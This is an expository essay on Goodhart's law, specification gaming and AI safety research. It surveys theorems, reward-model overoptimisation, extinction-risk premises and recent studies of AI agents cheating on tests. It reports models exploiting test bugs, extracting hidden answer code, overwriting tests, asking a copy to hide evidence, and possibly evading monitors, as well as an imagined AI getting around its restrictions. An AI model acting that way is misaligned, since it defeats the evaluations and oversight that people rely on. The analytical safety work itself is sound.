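Russell observed that optimising some features of a solution tends to push the others to extremes, which can make the outcome worse. The blog post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that this isn't obviously true, because the other features may have no reason to move if those in the objective only need to take ordinary values. A taxi driver who has to reach the airport by six can drive normally if she sets off at noon. If she has to get there as fast as possible, any caution slows her down.

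Suppose an island has 100 hectares of usable land, with houses on 10, fields on 30 and scrub on 60. Let a be the area of houses and s the area of fields. A planner's objective, U, includes only a, so he builds houses on the scrub until it runs out and then on the fields.

Whether this harms the islanders depends on V. If they can import food, they might value fields much as they value houses, with each extra hectare worth less than the one before, so that V = √a + √s. If they have to grow all their food, losing the last of the fields would be far worse, which we can represent with V = ln a + ln s, where ln is the natural logarithm.

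| Houses (a) | Fields (s) | V = √a + √s | V = ln a + ln s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 70 | 30 | 13.8 | 7.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | Falls without limit as s nears 0 |

In both cases the islanders gain at first, because building on scrub takes away nothing they value, and they lose once the planner starts building on the fields. With the square roots, they still end up better off than they were at the start. With the logarithms, they are worse off than at the start once fewer than 3.1 hectares of fields remain, and V can fall without limit.

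The land and the planner's objective are the same in both columns, so the difference comes only from the shape of V. If houses and fields were perfect substitutes, so that V = a + s, V would be 100 however he divided the land, and covering the fields would do no harm.

The infinite loss also depends on the scale. Since ln a + ln s = ln(as), we could instead define V as a times s, which ranks outcomes in the same order. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly model the value of the future as the product of several factors. On this scale, V rises from 300 to 2,100 and then falls to 0, so the islanders still end up worse off than they began, but their loss is finite.

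The fairly happy ending with the square roots depends on the scrub. If houses and fields had covered all 100 hectares from the start, any mix of the two would have been worth more than 10, because

$$(\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{s})^2 = 100 + 2\sqrt{as}.$$

The planner would then have left the islanders worse off than before. An optimiser's early gains may come from using spare resources. If so, they are weak evidence of what it will do once those resources run out.

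Anyone who knew the planner's objective could have predicted on the first day that he would cover the island with houses.

He can do this even if his objective gives fields some weight. If U = a + 0.9s, a hectare of fields counts for nine-tenths as much as a hectare of houses, but he still builds on every field because a hectare of fields never counts for more as fields become scarce. If U = 0.9 ln a + 0.1 ln s, fields get much less weight, but he stops at 90 hectares of houses and 10 of fields. The islanders are then better off than at the start on either version of V. An objective that accounts for scarcity can therefore be safer than one that doesn't, even if its weights are badly wrong and the other's are nearly right.

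The scarce resource can also be time. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can earn a large reward by reaching its final goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective also gives a small reward for being at a stepping stone on the way, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there. A student paid a little for each day of study might put off graduating for the same reason.

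### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies when leaving something out of an objective is certain to do harm. In its model, a state of the world is a list, x, of L attributes, and people want more of each. A constraint, C(x) ≤ 0, determines which states are possible, and C increases with every attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. The objective, U, increases with every attribute it includes, but it omits at least one. The optimiser keeps changing the world so that U approaches its highest possible value.

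The theorem has two conditions:

1. For every level u, the possible states with V(x) ≥ u form a compact set, which roughly means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. In practical terms, if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.
2. At least one of the attributes that U leaves out can fall low enough.

If both hold, V eventually falls to or below any level u, however bad, although a worse level may require the omitted attribute to fall further. The theorem's converse is that if the first condition fails, an optimiser could pursue at least one incomplete objective to the limit while V kept returning to some fixed level.

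The main part of the proof is short:

1. Choose any level u. Among the possible states where V is at least u, one has the highest score on U. Compactness guarantees this.
2. Starting from that state, take a little away from an omitted attribute and add a little to one that U counts. If the omitted attribute isn't already at its minimum, the new state is possible and has a higher score.
3. The highest scores of all therefore belong to states where V is below u, and an optimiser that keeps improving its score must end up there.

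On the island, the logarithmic V behaves as the theorem describes, because V falls without limit as the fields disappear. The square-root version fails the second condition, because losing all 30 hectares of fields lowers V by only √30, or about 5.5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler sufficient test for the first condition. Each attribute must contribute to V separately and use resources separately. As people get more of an attribute, the extra value per unit of resources must never rise and must eventually shrink towards zero. Each small increase in an attribute must also use resources at no less than some minimum rate. Such diminishing returns are common, which makes the condition easier to believe than a claim about most of outcome space.

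They illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but their objective counts only the first two, which are easier to measure. Users have limited attention, and the four compete for it. As the website optimises harder, V rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with every other pair of attributes the designers could have counted.

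The theorem describes what eventually happens if an optimiser pursues one fixed objective for ever. It doesn't specify how soon the harm begins, and people might change the objective before then. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the objective can work if it always counts the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use. The island's planner would count houses while another hectare of houses did more good than another hectare of fields, and then switch to counting fields.

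This remedy, too, works only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't prevent them from changing its objective. If it could destroy an attribute omitted from its objective for a tiny gain in its score, the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately.

Another remedy is to hold everything outside the objective constant, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. But designers would need to protect many things they may never have thought of. A third remedy is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that discuss this, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing an option whose score is high, but not so high that it takes you far from the situations in which people learned to trust the score. The islanders would have done well if the planner had stopped at 90 hectares.

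### Harmful and harmless cases

An objective can also be wrong in messier ways than omitting one attribute. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the score as V plus an error and study what happens to V as an optimiser selects for higher and higher scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi take the same approach and distinguish four results.

| Result | What happens as the optimiser pushes the score up |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays informative and V reaches its maximum |
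| Benign | The correlation between the score and V fades among the top options, but V still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | V stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | V falls to its minimum |

These labels compare V with its best and worst possible values, not with its current value, so a "weak" result can be excellent. Suppose V is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05. As the score rises, V levels off at about 0.95, so pushing the score higher eventually stops helping but does no harm.

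When errors have heavier tails, optimising harder can make the outcome worse. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same score. If errors follow a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. Poor options therefore tend to have the highest scores among those that pass a very high threshold, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang found when V was limited to values between 0 and 1.

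In the cases where a strong optimiser did worse than a random choice, low-value options also had larger errors. Trade-offs are one reason to expect this. On the island with no imported food, the planner's score is highest when no fields are left, which is when V is lowest, so the score overstates V most in the worst outcomes.

If errors have heavy tails and are independent of V, thinner tails make the problem milder. If errors depend on V, thinner tails can make it worse, and in one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples they make V fall faster. But some dependence is harmless. If V and the errors are both normally distributed and V varies more than the errors do, V rises without limit as optimisation increases, however closely the two are related.

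El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a website that recommends content to a user, whose tastes drift towards whatever the website has shown her. They compared 100,000 versions of the recommendation algorithm, which differed only in how strongly they reacted to her answers. The measure used to choose between them underestimated how easily her tastes would drift, but it had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version that scored highest on this measure scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539.

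The two versions used settings of 0.19 and 0.31, and the test covered a far wider range, so the failure didn't come from an unusual setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive but not compelling, because they invented the user and the algorithm.

### Experiments with reward models

Experiments with reward models, which learn from people to score a chatbot's answers, have provided more direct measurements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested what happens when a chatbot is optimised too hard for such a score. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's judgements of up to 90,000 pairs of answers, optimised a chatbot for a smaller model's score, and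 then scored its answers with the gold model.

One method was to generate n answers and keep the one that the smaller model scored highest. As n increased, the gold score rose and then fell. It followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where R is the improvement in the gold score and d measures how far the method has moved the chatbot from its original behaviour. The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

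The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. It may take an enormous search to get that far, because d grows very slowly with n:

$$d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Suppose the gold score peaks when the chatbot picks the best of 100 answers. According to the formula, it would have to pick the best of about five million before the result was no better than an answer chosen at random. Between those two points, more optimisation makes the answers worse, but they are still better than with none.

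Gao and colleagues point out that if the errors are normally distributed and independent of the gold score, the gold score would keep rising under the optimiser's curse, only more slowly than the smaller model's score. Because the gold score fell, either the errors had a different distribution or another variant of Goodhart's law was involved.

They also found that chatbots reached higher gold scores when the reward model was larger or had more training data, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation but exploited the reward model's mistakes by about the same amount. All of these chatbots were based on GPT-3, which is now old, and the gold model was only a substitute for human judgement.

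People's judgements can fail in a similar way. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk given while she worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) described research on tasks where the correct measure of success was known. After training on human feedback, people rated the system more highly, but its actual performance got worse. She explained that its answers had become harder for them to judge.

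Dragan thought imperfect learned objectives were doing little harm at the time because systems couldn't yet do anything very consequential and weren't good at optimising their objectives in new situations. She expected the large risks to come when systems could pursue goals coherently in such situations, so neither reason is very reassuring about more capable systems.

### An extinction-level version

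Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the most extreme form of the claim, which they call the extinction-level Goodhart's law. In its weak version, this is the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether it is true, and "the extreme" may require more optimisation than any real AI will ever achieve. The argument they consider has four premises:

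1. People's attempts to specify their values will be imperfect, because concepts such as happiness and being alive are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An AI with a wrong goal will have reason to disrupt the world, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. They would probably also object to the disruption, which could give the AI a reason to kill them first.
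4. Restrictions on the AI's actions will fail if it is powerful enough. It could act through people, build other machines, dismantle the restrictions or do something that nobody foresaw.

Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with an imagined robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot might persuade somebody to carry out its instructions, or rub out the chalk.

The second and third premises describe the same kind of trade-off as in the island example, but with matter and energy instead of land. Only the end of the fourth premise mentions novelty, as one of several ways around a restriction. A way around a restriction can also be predictable, since everyone may have expected the robot to rub out the chalk.

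Chatbots can discuss happiness quite sensibly without a definition in terms of physics, so the first premise may seem out of date. Dragan said she used to worry about a cleaning robot that didn't realise people would want it to leave a house of cards standing. By 2024 she expected a model to know this, but she worried that training gives the system an objective based on people's feedback, not on what the model knows about their wishes. She thought asking the model what people want was a promising alternative, but its answers could still change with the wording of the question.

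Kovarik and colleagues argue that simple models can't test the argument. If someone says that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, you can't check the claim with a model in which the Moon stands still. Similarly, a model in which an AI chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" can't show whether people's values are hard to specify.

A suitable model would have to represent what people care about without building it in as a basic ingredient. The AI would need to be able to take almost anything apart, and human extinction would have to be possible. The model would also need to give the AI at least one way around restrictions, such as other agents who react flexibly or the ability to copy itself.

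Each requirement makes the model more complicated. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that if the model met them all, even experts might be unable to find the AI's best strategy and prove it is best. Experiments with real AIs could cause the disaster they were meant to study. The danger might therefore be real but undetectable with current scientific methods.

By these standards, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is too simple, because it treats the wellbeing of a community as a ready-made number. Their theorem proves that trade-offs can do unlimited harm under certain conditions, but it doesn't show whether those conditions hold for almost every goal a real AI might have. The lack of a suitable model isn't evidence for the extinction hypothesis either. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that researchers may be able to study parts of the problem separately.

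### How this differs from counting outcomes

The argument from trade-offs and the argument that most outcomes are bad can both support the conclusion that a strong optimiser will do harm, but they need different premises.

| | Counting outcomes | Trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true of V | Nearly all outcomes are worse than the familiar region | V falls steeply when something important runs out |
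| What must be true of U | Its highest score tells us nothing about V | It omits or undervalues something that competes with what it counts |
| What the optimiser must do | Search far beyond familiar outcomes | Carry on after the spare resources have gone |
| Does it need a measure of outcome space? | Yes | No |

On the island with no imported food, if the planner used all the land and chose the area of houses at random, with every area from 0 to 100 hectares equally likely, about 94% of the results would be better than the start. He ends up in the other 6% because he chooses according to his objective. Someone who assumed that his choice was as good as a random draw would be too optimistic.

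The argument from trade-offs therefore avoids the problem of defining "most". It still needs evidence that an AI's objective will leave out something important, and whether it does depends partly on how engineers train the AI. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI that refuses certain actions and otherwise follows instructions, unless the refusals fail.

An optimiser won't necessarily use up something that its objective omits. The omitted thing may not compete with anything the objective includes, or the optimiser may need it to achieve the objective. A factory owner who cares only about output still has a reason to keep his workers fed. An AI that relied on people to run its power stations would have a similar reason to keep them alive, but only until machines could do the work more cheaply.

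## What surprises from real optimisers show

Scientists and engineers have run strong optimisers for decades, and the results have often surprised them. The recorded cases range from virtual creatures that fell over instead of walking to an odd-looking spacecraft antenna that worked better than a conventional one. These cases show fairly clearly what can happen when an optimiser searches beyond what its designers considered, but it is much harder to tell from them how often a surprise does harm.

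### Surprises from digital evolution

Digital evolution is a search method that imitates breeding, usually by copying candidate designs with random changes, scoring them on an objective called a fitness function, and breeding from those that score highest. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is what they believed was the first collection of surprises from this field. They asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes. By "surprise" they mean an outcome very different from what the experimenter expected, so all the cases were unanticipated, but many were not undesirable.

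"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" groups its cases into four kinds. In the first, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted. Karl Sims hoped to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and stiff, and fell over instead of walking. In another case, a program that repairs faulty code had to fix a sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so the repair program made the sorting program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

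The second group exploited bugs. Robert Feldt was evolving a system to stop aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and he got nearly perfect scores suspiciously early. The winning designs applied so much force that the simulator couldn't store the number and sometimes recorded it as zero, which scored as a perfectly gentle stop.

The third group contains legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. Antoine Cully's team searched for ways a damaged six-legged robot could walk, for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed it couldn't walk without any feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which the robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. The last group contains results that unexpectedly resembled nature, such as self-copying programs that became parasites on one another.

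Many of these surprises were welcome for one purpose and unwelcome for another.

| Surprise | Welcome to someone who wanted | Unwelcome to someone who wanted |
|---|---|---|
| An agent found a bug in the video game Q\*bert that kept giving it points | A high score (nearly a million, when the record was about 24,000) | An agent that completes the levels |
| A program playing five-in-a-row on an infinite board made a move so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed | To win the student competition | A program that plays well |
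| A landing simulator recorded a huge force as zero | To find faults in software | A safe landing |
| Some robots lit up near poison after their rivals had learned to treat the light as a sign of food | To study how deception evolves | Robots that help one another |

A few surprises were neither good nor bad. One swimming creature had a tiny fin on its back that seemed to do nothing. The fin was the remains of a large block that had got in the way. Evolution could shrink the block but not delete it, because the software had no mutation that removed body parts.

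Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook solution is to steer gently towards it, but many of their robots got there by spinning. They found that a very large part of the space of possible settings produces spinning, while very little of it produces gentle steering, which needs a delicate balance. A counting argument would therefore have helped predict that robots would spin, but not whether spinning would work well. Spinning was better than the textbook solution in several ways, since the spinning robots coped with higher speeds and were less likely to get stuck in corners.

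### Move 37, an antenna and a boat race

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a list of around 60 cases in which an AI system met the literal terms of its objective without achieving what its designers intended. In one, a robot arm was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its objective rewarded the height of the red block's underside, so the arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

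Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind argue that the same ingenuity produces welcome and unwelcome solutions. A system that finds unusual ways to score well will do what people want if the objective is right, and fail to if it is wrong. They place both kinds of solution on one spectrum and say that there is no objective way to tell them apart. Judging how clever or strange a solution is certainly won't do it. Someone testing a learning algorithm might be pleased with the upside-down block, because it shows that the algorithm can find high scores.

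Their example of a welcome surprise is move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Google put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. This figure measures how unfamiliar the move was to human players, which isn't quite the same as how unexpected it was to AlphaGo's builders. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying that this move convinced him the program was creative.

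Two games later, Lee played a move that was just as improbable by the same measure, and it helped him win. DeepMind had now seen two equally unlikely moves, one that helped its program and one that hurt it. AlphaGo's surprises tended to be good for its builders because the rules of Go define exactly what counts as winning. DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win, and AlphaGo was optimising for winning, so U and V were the same.

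Engineers rarely have an objective as exact as that, but they can sometimes get close. In 2006 the American space agency NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that an evolutionary search had designed. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes them as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who ran the search, say the antenna had an unusual, organic-looking structure. In tests on a model of the spacecraft, two evolved antennas had an efficiency of 93%, compared with 38% for two that a contractor had designed conventionally. The evolved design also took about three person-months of work instead of five.

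The first design the search produced met its original requirements but never flew. Linden and colleagues had scored it on how well it sent and received signals at the angles the mission needed, which didn't include straight up. They had also required four identical arms, and an antenna with that symmetry has a blind spot directly above it. This didn't matter until NASA moved the satellites to a lower orbit, where they needed coverage overhead. The engineers then changed the objective and the permitted shapes, and had a new antenna in less than a month.

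OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a less welcome surprise. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. They assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. But the agent found a lagoon where it could circle for ever, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

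OpenAI called the agent's behaviour harmless and amusing in a game, and said that imperfect objectives often work well. It was unforeseen and worse than finishing the race, but it did almost no damage compared with leaving the game switched off.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better algorithm can make a slightly wrong objective more troublesome, because it may find an intricate exploit that a worse algorithm would miss. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that chatbot quality rose and then fell with harder optimisation.

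### New mathematics and cheating on tests

Recent AI systems still produce both kinds of surprise. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to propose solutions, an evolutionary search to improve them and an automatic check to score them. AlphaEvolve found constructions that matched or improved on the best-known results for long-standing mathematical problems.

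AlphaEvolve was designed mainly for problems where the goal is to build an object with some measurable property, such as satisfying an inequality with a better constant than any found before. In these problems the score is close to what mathematicians want. They can also check a new object without understanding how the system found it, so they needn't worry if the object is strange.

Many of the unwelcome cases come from tests of AI agents. In June, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

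METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
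|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if you discard the attempts where it cheated.

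For the same runs, the figure is 270 hours if every run that gets the score counts as a success, and 11.3 hours if the model must also do the task within the rules, which is what METR wanted to measure. The gap is large because the model often got the score by breaking the rules.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based partly on other test results and long-term trends. None of the figures measures harm. A model that finds hidden source code has shown a real skill, but whether that skill causes harm depends on where the model uses it.

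### Why a list of surprises gives no rate of harm

A long list of unwelcome surprises doesn't show that surprises are usually unwelcome, because the cases people write up may be very different from the cases that happen. Suppose that 500 good surprises and 500 bad ones occur, and that people write up 2% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. They publish 10 good cases and 200 bad ones, so about 95% of the published cases are bad, although only half of the surprises were.

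In general, if there are G good surprises and B bad ones, and people publish them at rates $r_G$ and $r_B$, then

$$\frac{\text{published bad cases}}{\text{published good cases}} = \frac{B}{G}\times\frac{r_B}{r_G}.$$

In the example, $r_B/r_G$ is 20. The bias could also go the other way, so the next table includes the case where good surprises are 20 times as likely to be published as bad ones.

| Share of all surprises that are bad | Published share if bad ones are 20 times as likely to appear | Published share if good ones are 20 times as likely to appear |
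|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 90% | 99% | 31% |

Either bias is plausible. Bad surprises make good warnings and funny stories, and some lists include only those. Krakovna and colleagues' list is limited to cases where a system failed to do what people intended, so it would contain no good surprises however common they were. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues AI failures, includes the boat race and classifies the problem as occurring after deployment, although OpenAI was using the game as an internal test.

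Companies have good reason to publicise a brilliant move or a new mathematical result. Lehman and colleagues say most surprises in their field had gone unpublished, often because they interfered with the research. Scientists usually fixed the bug and reported only the final, successful experiment.

Their collection can't be a fair sample, because they picked what they called the "greatest hits". Only five of the 27 stories with their own headings are about badly chosen fitness functions, even though the researchers think such functions are probably the most common source of surprise in digital evolution.

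Even a complete list of surprises wouldn't show how often optimisers do something bad, because it would leave out the runs that surprised nobody. The 500 bad surprises in the example would mean that a quarter of all runs ended in a bad surprise if there were 2,000 runs, but only one in 4,000 if there were two million.

### Studies that count every attempt

To estimate a rate, you need to know how many times something happened and how many times it could have happened. Several recent studies of cheating give both numbers.

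*CheatBench* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives agents tasks with planted opportunities to cheat in ten categories, such as mathematical research, coding and office work. An agent's overall score is the equally weighted average of the ten categories. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the cheating rates were 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5.

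These figures aren't quite probabilities of cheating, though IT Brew calls them that. In software engineering, *CheatBench* counts a task as cheating if any recorded attempt at it involved cheating, so a model that cheated once in several tries would count the same as one that cheated every time. In another category, which measures flattery, the score isn't a frequency. The figures also depend on the opportunities in the test. An agent that cheats 75% of the time when it has an easy opportunity would cheat on less than 1% of ordinary tasks if only one in 100 offered such an opportunity. *CheatBench* also warns that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities planted in the test.

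Other studies have found much lower rates. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues of successful runs on Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges. In 16 of the 464 runs, or 3.4%, the agent had looked up published solutions or overwritten the tests. The audit's definition of cheating excluded failed attempts, so a broader one would probably have given a higher figure.

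The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on similar challenges and found that all of them tried to cheat. That would be true even if each model had cheated only once in a thousand runs, so the rates are more informative. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When the institute asked models afterwards about what they had done, they said it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

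These studies are good evidence that today's agents often pursue a score and neglect the task. They don't show what proportion of surprises are bad, because the researchers looked for one kind of bad behaviour and didn't count pleasant surprises. Much of the cheating was also expected, since the people who planted opportunities to cheat thought some agents would take them.

A study of how often surprises are bad would have to record what the designers expected before each run, keep every result, and ask people to judge the results without knowing which ones were unexpected. Lehman and colleagues suggest a simpler study, a survey that asks researchers how often their systems surprise them. The resulting rate of surprise would depend on what researchers remember and are willing to admit.

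### When people can inspect the result and reject it

Most of the bad surprises in Lehman and colleagues' collection did little harm beyond wasting time, because somebody looked at the result and discarded it. When Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, the scores suddenly improved almost tenfold. He watched the creatures and saw that they were somersaulting without jumping. In another project, a geologist looked at some high-scoring maps of underground rock and immediately said that no experienced person could take them seriously.

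An optimiser that often goes wrong can still be very useful if people check its work. Suppose that half of its surprising designs are bad, and that engineers reject nine in ten of the bad ones and keep all the good ones. From 100 such designs, they will keep 50 good ones and five bad ones, so about 9% of the designs they use will be bad. NASA's engineers had this protection because they could test the antenna in a special chamber before putting it in space.

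This protection depends partly on people being able to check a result before it has an effect. They can do that with an antenna or a mathematical construction, but an agent that uses a computer may change something before anyone checks. IT Brew mentions a series of recent security incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions while pursuing the goals of a test.

A bad result can also go unnoticed because it looks good. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp an object from human feedback. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made people think it was holding the object. When agents leave a record of their actions, reviewing it can help. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), report that agents can use their tools to cheat on tests, and CAISI recommends reading the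 transcripts of test runs to catch this.

But if people keep rejecting the bad results they notice, the search may favour bad results they don't notice. Charles Ofria ran into this problem in an experiment with digital organisms. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves during it. When he made the test look like their normal environment, they evolved to use their speed-boosting abilities only some of the time, so some passed by luck. He finally succeeded by monitoring how fast they copied themselves outside the test.

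These organisms were very simple programs with no understanding of what Ofria was doing, but selection alone produced behaviour that got past his check. It is unclear how far this applies to training modern AI models, but METR has a similar worry. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

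METR gives specific reasons for not treating a fall in incidents as good news by itself. The incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and METR saw the model reason about the test it was taking. METR is therefore not simply treating every result as bad news, as Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of doing. Fewer incidents would still be good news if there were independent grounds for thinking that people would have caught any others.

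The published record can't show how many bad surprises go unnoticed, because people can only write up the ones they notice. If they caught 90 bad results and missed ten, the record would include only the 90, and checking would seem to work perfectly. It would look the same if they had missed a thousand. For stronger systems, the number of missed cases matters most, and METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't establish whether models are just getting better at evading the monitors. Establishing that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

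## Whether novelty is a reason for caution even if it is not harm

Someone can accept that strange outcomes are often harmless and still want to avoid them because we can't evaluate them well. This position claims less than the view that most outcomes are bad, and it doesn't need a measure of outcome space. But its supporters still have to decide how much to give up for the sake of caution, and knowing what share of outcomes are bad wouldn't be enough to decide that.

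### Size and reversibility

Suppose you can take either of two gambles, or refuse both and get 0. The first gives you a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 20. The second gives you a 90% chance of losing 0.1, which you can easily win back, and a 10% chance of gaining 20. On average they are worth

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-20) = -1.1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times (-0.1) + 0.1 \times 20 = 1.91.$$

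A reasonable person would refuse the first gamble, although it usually turns out well, and take the second, although it usually turns out badly. Drug research is like the second gamble, since most compounds fail at a modest cost and a few save many lives.

It also matters whether you can undo a loss. If you could reverse the loss of 20 by giving up 1, the first gamble would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and would be worth taking. If the loss is permanent, repeating the gamble is dangerous, because ten rounds give you a 65% chance of losing 20 at least once. Ten rounds of the second gamble give you the same chance of winning 20 at least once, and you can't lose more than 1 in total.

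Investigating first is worth much more in the first gamble. If you could learn the result beforehand, you would play only when you were going to win, which would raise your average result from 0 to 0.9. In the second gamble, the same knowledge would raise the average from 1.91 to 2, a gain of 0.09. So not knowing what an option will do is a strong reason to investigate first when it might do something terrible and permanent, but a weak reason when the worst result is a small loss.

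*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that nearly all theories of machine learning assume a system can recover from any mistake. It describes an agent that recognises unfamiliar situations and asks a human mentor what to do. Under standard assumptions, the agent gradually needs less help and does nearly as well as its mentor, even if some mistakes are permanent. But in a situation that nobody has met before, the mentor may not know what to do either.

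An agent can also learn which actions are hard to undo. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a method that learns this from the order in which events happen. For example, glasses often break but don't become whole again. Researchers have mostly looked for risky actions by language model agents when evaluating them, not when training them.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit how far an optimiser strays from ordinary behaviour, without anyone having to say which strange options are dangerous. She called the resulting agent a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea, and she presented it in 2016. A quantiliser chooses as follows:

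1. It starts with a trusted base distribution, γ, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it.
2. It ranks the actions by their expected score on U.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q is 1, the quantiliser imitates people. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser, but only over actions that people might conceivably take.

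Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which can be zero or more. The actions the quantiliser keeps have a total base probability of q, so to make their probabilities add up to 1 it divides each by q. It gives every other action a probability of 0. (An action on the boundary may get something in between.) The probability that it takes action a, written Q(a), is therefore never more than γ(a)/q. Multiplying by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

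$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]}{q}.$$

A quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, which represents ordinary behaviour. If q is 0.01 and the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.001, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 0.1.

Suppose that one person in 100,000 would choose the ticket with two nights on airport benches. A site that maximises its score buys the traveller that ticket every time, while a quantiliser with q = 0.01 buys it at most one time in 1,000.

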